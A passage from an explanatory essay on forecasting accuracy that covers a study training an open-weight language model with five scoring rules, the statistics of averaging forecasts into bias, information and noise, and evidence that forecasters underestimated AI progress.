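Turtel and colleagues applied the same decomposition to a language model in August 2026. Satopää and Tetlock were co-authors, along with three employees of the forecasting company Lightning Rod Labs. The team trained GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, on 7,076 resolved questions about news events, then tested it on another 965. Lightning Rod's software generated the questions.

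For each question, the language model received summaries of news articles published before a cutoff date, then gave the probability of an event 7 to 90 days ahead. During training, it answered each question eight times. A scoring rule graded the eight answers against the outcome, and the training algorithm made the reasoning behind the better-than-average answers more likely.

The researchers repeated the training with five different scoring rules. Under all five, reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected score, but the rules penalise errors differently. The logarithmic rule penalises confident mistakes especially heavily. The Beta(2,8) rule gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, and the Beta(8,8) rule to errors near 50%. The Brier and spherical rules vary more smoothly across the scale.

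Before training, the language model had a Brier score of 0.186 on the test questions. The table gives the score after training and the estimated contribution of each component, as a percentage of the untrained model's predicted score. A negative figure means the component became worse.

| Scoring rule | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 6.06% | 1.29% | 2.60% |
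| Brier | 0.165 | 5.75% | 3.70% | 0.44% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 6.35% | 2.16% | −0.38% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 6.63% | 1.90% | 0.36% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 3.73% | 3.68% | −1.57% |

Under every scoring rule, most of the language model's gain came from less bias. Less noise contributed about a quarter of the gain under the logarithmic rule and almost nothing under the Brier rule. The result for people was nearly the reverse, since training removed noise and left their bias almost unchanged.

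The two kinds of training were very different, which may explain the contrast. People took a tutorial of less than an hour, with instructions to look for base rates. The language model received thousands of graded examples from the same source as the test questions, with almost the same base rate (27.0% in training and 28.5% in the test). After training, it gave low probabilities much more often. It may have learned mainly that most events in such questions don't happen. If so, some of the gain could disappear on questions with a different base rate.

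The scoring rule seemed to affect the kind of improvement more than its size. To check that this was not specific to one training run, Turtel and colleagues trained the model three times with the logarithmic rule and three times with the Brier rule. The average Brier scores were almost the same, at 0.1651 and 0.1662. The Brier rule again produced more information, while the logarithmic rule produced less noise and less bias. The posterior probability of each difference was above 0.999.

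The differences in information and noise could still reflect only how confident the forecasts were. Estimated information and noise both rise when forecasts are made more extreme and fall when they are made less extreme. The researchers also measured how well the forecasts ranked events that happened above events that did not, which such adjustments leave unchanged. The average on this measure was 0.7395 under both rules. The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes harshly, so perhaps it simply trained the model to make less extreme forecasts without much changing its ability to rank events by likelihood.

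Turtel and colleagues studied only one base model, one set of questions and one training configuration, and ran three of the five rules once. The amount of computation also varied by rule, since the longest answers (under Beta(8,8)) were about seven times as long as the shortest (under the spherical rule).

The "forecasters" in the main analysis were five answers that the same model gave to each question, differing only through random sampling. Because the answers share the same training and news summaries, they are much less independent than five people would be, and the noise estimates may not be comparable with those from the tournament. People also did not answer the same questions, which would be the most direct way to find out whether language models and people make different kinds of errors.

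## What this means for forecasts of AI progress

People who plan around AI progress can usually consult many forecasts, from expert surveys, forecasting platforms and prediction markets. Averaging these forecasts will remove much of their error if it is mostly noise, but any bias the forecasters share will remain in the average.

### What averaging can fix

Suppose every forecaster in a group has a downward bias of 0.3 on the probit scale, which turns a 50% forecast into 38%. Each forecaster also has independent noise with a variance of 0.25. On the probit scale, the average squared difference between a single forecast and the one the forecaster would have made without bias or noise is 0.3² + 0.25 = 0.34. Averaging more forecasts shrinks only the 0.25 that comes from noise.

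| Forecasts averaged | Error from bias | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| No limit | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The first five forecasters provide most of the benefit, and no crowd can get its error below 0.09. This minimum is higher if forecasters share some of their noise. If half the noise variance came from a rumour that everyone had read, a crowd of 25 would still have an error of 0.22.

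In their follow-up study, Satopää and colleagues applied the BIN model to combined forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Thirty days before questions resolved, averaging untrained individuals' probabilities reduced noise, which lowered their expected Brier score by 0.07. Averaging also increased bias and lost information, which raised the score by 0.02, so the net improvement was about 0.05.

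The extra bias arises because noise pulls averaged probabilities towards 50%, as in the earlier example where a noisy 84% forecast averaged 74%. Averaging on the probit scale and then converting back would give 84%. In the tournament data, probit averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, leaving bias and information roughly unchanged. Dropping the most extreme forecasts before averaging also helped, but there is no principled way to decide in advance how many to drop.

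Averaging forecasts can lose information because it treats all disagreement as noise. Suppose two analysts start from even odds, and each sees a different, independent piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had both pieces of evidence would say 84%.

Satopää's regularised Bayesian aggregator is designed to recover this lost knowledge. It estimates how much of the disagreement could reflect different information, and usually moves the average further from 50%. It reduced bias and noise and increased information, with the reduction in noise accounting for about half of the improvement. With only five forecasts it matched the probit average, and it gained more from larger crowds. However, it did worse than the probit average when nearly all the forecasters were on the same team. Teammates had already pooled their evidence, so their remaining disagreement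 was mostly noise, and the method treated some of that noise as information. For superforecasters, no method clearly beat a simple average.

The project also ran two prediction markets in its second year, one for trained and one for untrained traders. They traded contracts that paid $1 if an event happened, so a price of 60 cents implied a 60% chance. The markets improved all three components and reduced the Brier score more than any other method that needs no record of past performance. Their clearest advantage over the Bayesian method was in information. The researchers also found that markets reduced bias more, although in their discussion they describe statistical methods as slightly better at this. One year of market data is probably too little to settle which reduces bias more.

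### Which way AI forecasts have missed

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022 for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
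|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these figures are the probabilities each group assigned to progress at least as fast as what occurred, a calibrated group's figures should average about 50% over many questions. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate across all the tournament's resolved questions.

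The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), shows the same tendency. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers forecasts from late 2025 for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. Soon after the survey closed, a model reached the median expert's forecast for 2030. That jump looks larger than it was, because the model had solved five of 15 problems.

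A later wave of the survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a result close to the panel's median forecasts for the end of the year.

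Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, was higher than most but still much too low.

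| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
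| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Forecasts that mostly miss in the same direction suggest a shared bias, since independent noise would have put some medians too high and others too low. Todd also names two mistakes that many people could have shared. One was expecting the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow towards the older trend. The other was reading benchmark scores on the wrong scale. Near the bottom of a benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. However, neither Todd nor the institute fitted the BIN model, so these results do not measure μ.

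The tournament forecasters of 2011 to 2015 had the opposite problem. Untrained individuals judged changes from the status quo to be about twice as likely as they should have. Expecting less change would have helped them, but it would have made most of these AI forecasts worse.

Other evidence suggests that the bias is narrower than a general tendency to expect too little change. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and found no overall bias. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The participants in the 2022 tournament were also too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected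 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Some forecasts of AI capabilities were also good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts in one survey were about right for two benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and fairly close for two more. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Some people expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP so far.

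The typical forecaster has probably underestimated what AI systems can do, especially on tests of mathematics and programming. The evidence of bias in forecasts of AI's wider effects is much weaker.

### Why nobody can simply fit the model

Researchers would need many resolved questions to measure the bias properly, and AI questions resolve slowly. The BIN analysis of the Good Judgment Project used yes/no questions open for at most 180 days. Three years after the 2022 tournament, only 38 of its 172 questions across all subjects had resolved, and the next group resolves in 2030. The LEAP experts' median date for artificial general intelligence, defined in the survey as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, is 2050.

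Many AI forecasts are also dates or benchmark scores, which researchers would have to convert into yes/no questions. A benchmark score forecast could become several questions, such as whether the score will pass 30%, 50% or 70%. That would produce more data points without much more evidence, because one strong model could resolve all of them.

Different benchmarks have the same problem. Better training methods and more computing power raise scores in mathematics, programming and reading together, so the outcomes break the model's assumption of independence. For n questions whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent questions for estimating an average error is

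n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Forty questions with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair amount to 40/20.5, or just under two, independent questions. A thousand such questions would still amount to fewer than two. The 0.5 is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true correlation.

If the four AI results from the 2022 tournament were independent, a calibrated group would have about a one in a thousand chance of averaging 9.7% or lower. If one surge in the ability of language models decided all four, the chance would be one in ten. For the experts' average of 24.6%, the chance rises from about one in 25 to one in four. One surprise could therefore explain all four misses. The underestimates of benchmarks in Prieto's data and the LEAP surveys are more persuasive because they come from different periods, although the same long trend in AI could explain both.

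The BIN model also assigns one bias to all questions. If forecasts are too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power, the two errors partly cancel in the estimate of μ. The model would count the remaining variation as noise, even though every forecaster had made the same errors and averaging their forecasts would not remove them. Researchers could fit the model to each category separately, but they would then have even fewer questions for each estimate.

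### How noise could still matter

Most recorded AI forecasts are medians. Taking a median removes much of the noise, so the remaining error will look like bias even if individual forecasters are very noisy. In the averaging example above, noise makes up 74% of the squared error of one forecast but only 10% of that of the average of 25. Noise may well be the larger problem for someone who relies on a single expert, and bias for someone who reads a survey.

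The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecasts in its 2022 tournament were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. That result covers all subjects, not just AI, and the institute did not divide the gain into bias, information and noise. But a median cannot remove an error that everyone shares, so differences between participants must have caused a good deal of inaccuracy.

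LEAP has suggestive evidence about consistency. In 2025 and again nine months later, panellists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technological importance. Experts' average estimate rose by 0.20 of a level and superforecasters' by 0.39. Yet 11% of the participants who answered both times lowered their estimates by more than a full level, while 15% raised theirs by that much. Some may have had good reasons to change their estimates, but others may have read the vague scale differently the second time. Asking people the same question twice within a few days would help distinguish these explanations, because little news arrives in between.

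Disagreement between experts is even harder to interpret. The top quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by 2030, nearly double the median expert's forecast. An engineer who has seen an unreleased model and an economist who has studied how slowly companies adopt new tools could disagree widely without either forecast being noisy. In panellists' written reasons, the Forecasting Research Institute found that some attributed high company valuations and data-centre construction to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies earn far more without hiring. A simple average of such forecasts loses some of what each side knows.

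Satopää and colleagues suspect that this matters less for distant events, because forecasters are then about equally ignorant. That was reasonable for the Syrian civil war in 2011, but it seems less safe for AI, where employees of the leading companies can see results months before anyone else. Satopää and colleagues also suggest asking forecasters to separate the parts of their judgment, such as the base rate and the historical comparison they used. Forecasters can then correct the mistake if they disagree only because one of them misread a base rate, or share their evidence if that is what differs.

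Metaculus's contests between people and AI forecasting programs (bots) show the limits of adding more forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below a team of ten professional forecasters, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The bot team had been 20 points behind a year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025. But a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, and every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the team of ten.

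If the bots had differed only in independent noise, the largest team should have done best. The weaker bots probably had less information, shared biases or made similar random errors, perhaps because many of them used the same underlying models and news searches. The scores are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. A tie on the contest's general questions also does not mean that bots can forecast AI progress. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters both underestimate AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Adding bots to a human panel may therefore reduce noise without correcting this bias.

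### Practices the evidence supports

Forecasters can reduce bias by extrapolating the current trend before they consider reasons to depart from it. In the 2022 tournament, individuals failed to beat a simple trend line, and even the median forecast showed no clear advantage over it. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, but the lesson also applies to the AI questions that forecasters got wrong. Some of the people who underestimated progress on Cybench had reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extrapolating existing results. Benchmark trends should be drawn on a scale where doubling from 2% and doubling from 10% are similar steps. Extrapolation suits capabilities best. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who took trend graphs seriously did well on technical progress but much worse on politics and culture.

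Averaging forecasts reduces noise. The average of five independent forecasts is much better than a single forecast, and a probit average avoids the pull towards 50%. Forecasters should record their estimates before they see anyone else's, so that one person's error does not spread to the rest.

Pushing the average forecast away from 50%, as the Bayesian method usually does, needs more care. In the Good Judgment Project, this reduced bias because most forecasts of change were too high and the adjustment lowered them. On AI questions, it could increase bias. Multiplying the probit of a 10% forecast by 1.5 lowers the forecast to about 3%, which would have increased the superforecasters' errors in the 2022 tournament.

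Forecasters should share evidence after their first estimates and then forecast again, so that each has more information. Teams in the Good Judgment Project became better informed and less noisy. Sharing evidence also makes a simple average of the forecasts more suitable, because less of the remaining disagreement reflects private knowledge. A panel on AI needs people who know different things, such as how models are trained and how businesses use them.

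The superforecasters' results suggest that choosing forecasters by their record can reduce bias and noise and increase information. The Metaculus scores also suggest that forecasters should not all be given equal weight. A forecaster's record should include questions about AI, since superforecasters underestimated AI progress despite their general skill.

Organisations that collect forecasts should also record whether each forecast was too high or too low, separately for benchmarks, revenue and social effects, because a Brier score alone doesn't show the direction of the error. With enough results, they can correct future forecasts for the bias they find. When Satopää and colleagues combined three ways of learning from past forecasts, nearly all the reduction in bias came from this kind of recalibration. At long horizons, though, it sometimes added noise by correcting for chance patterns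 in the data that didn't last. AI forecasting has so far produced few independent results, so a partial correction is safer than a full one.
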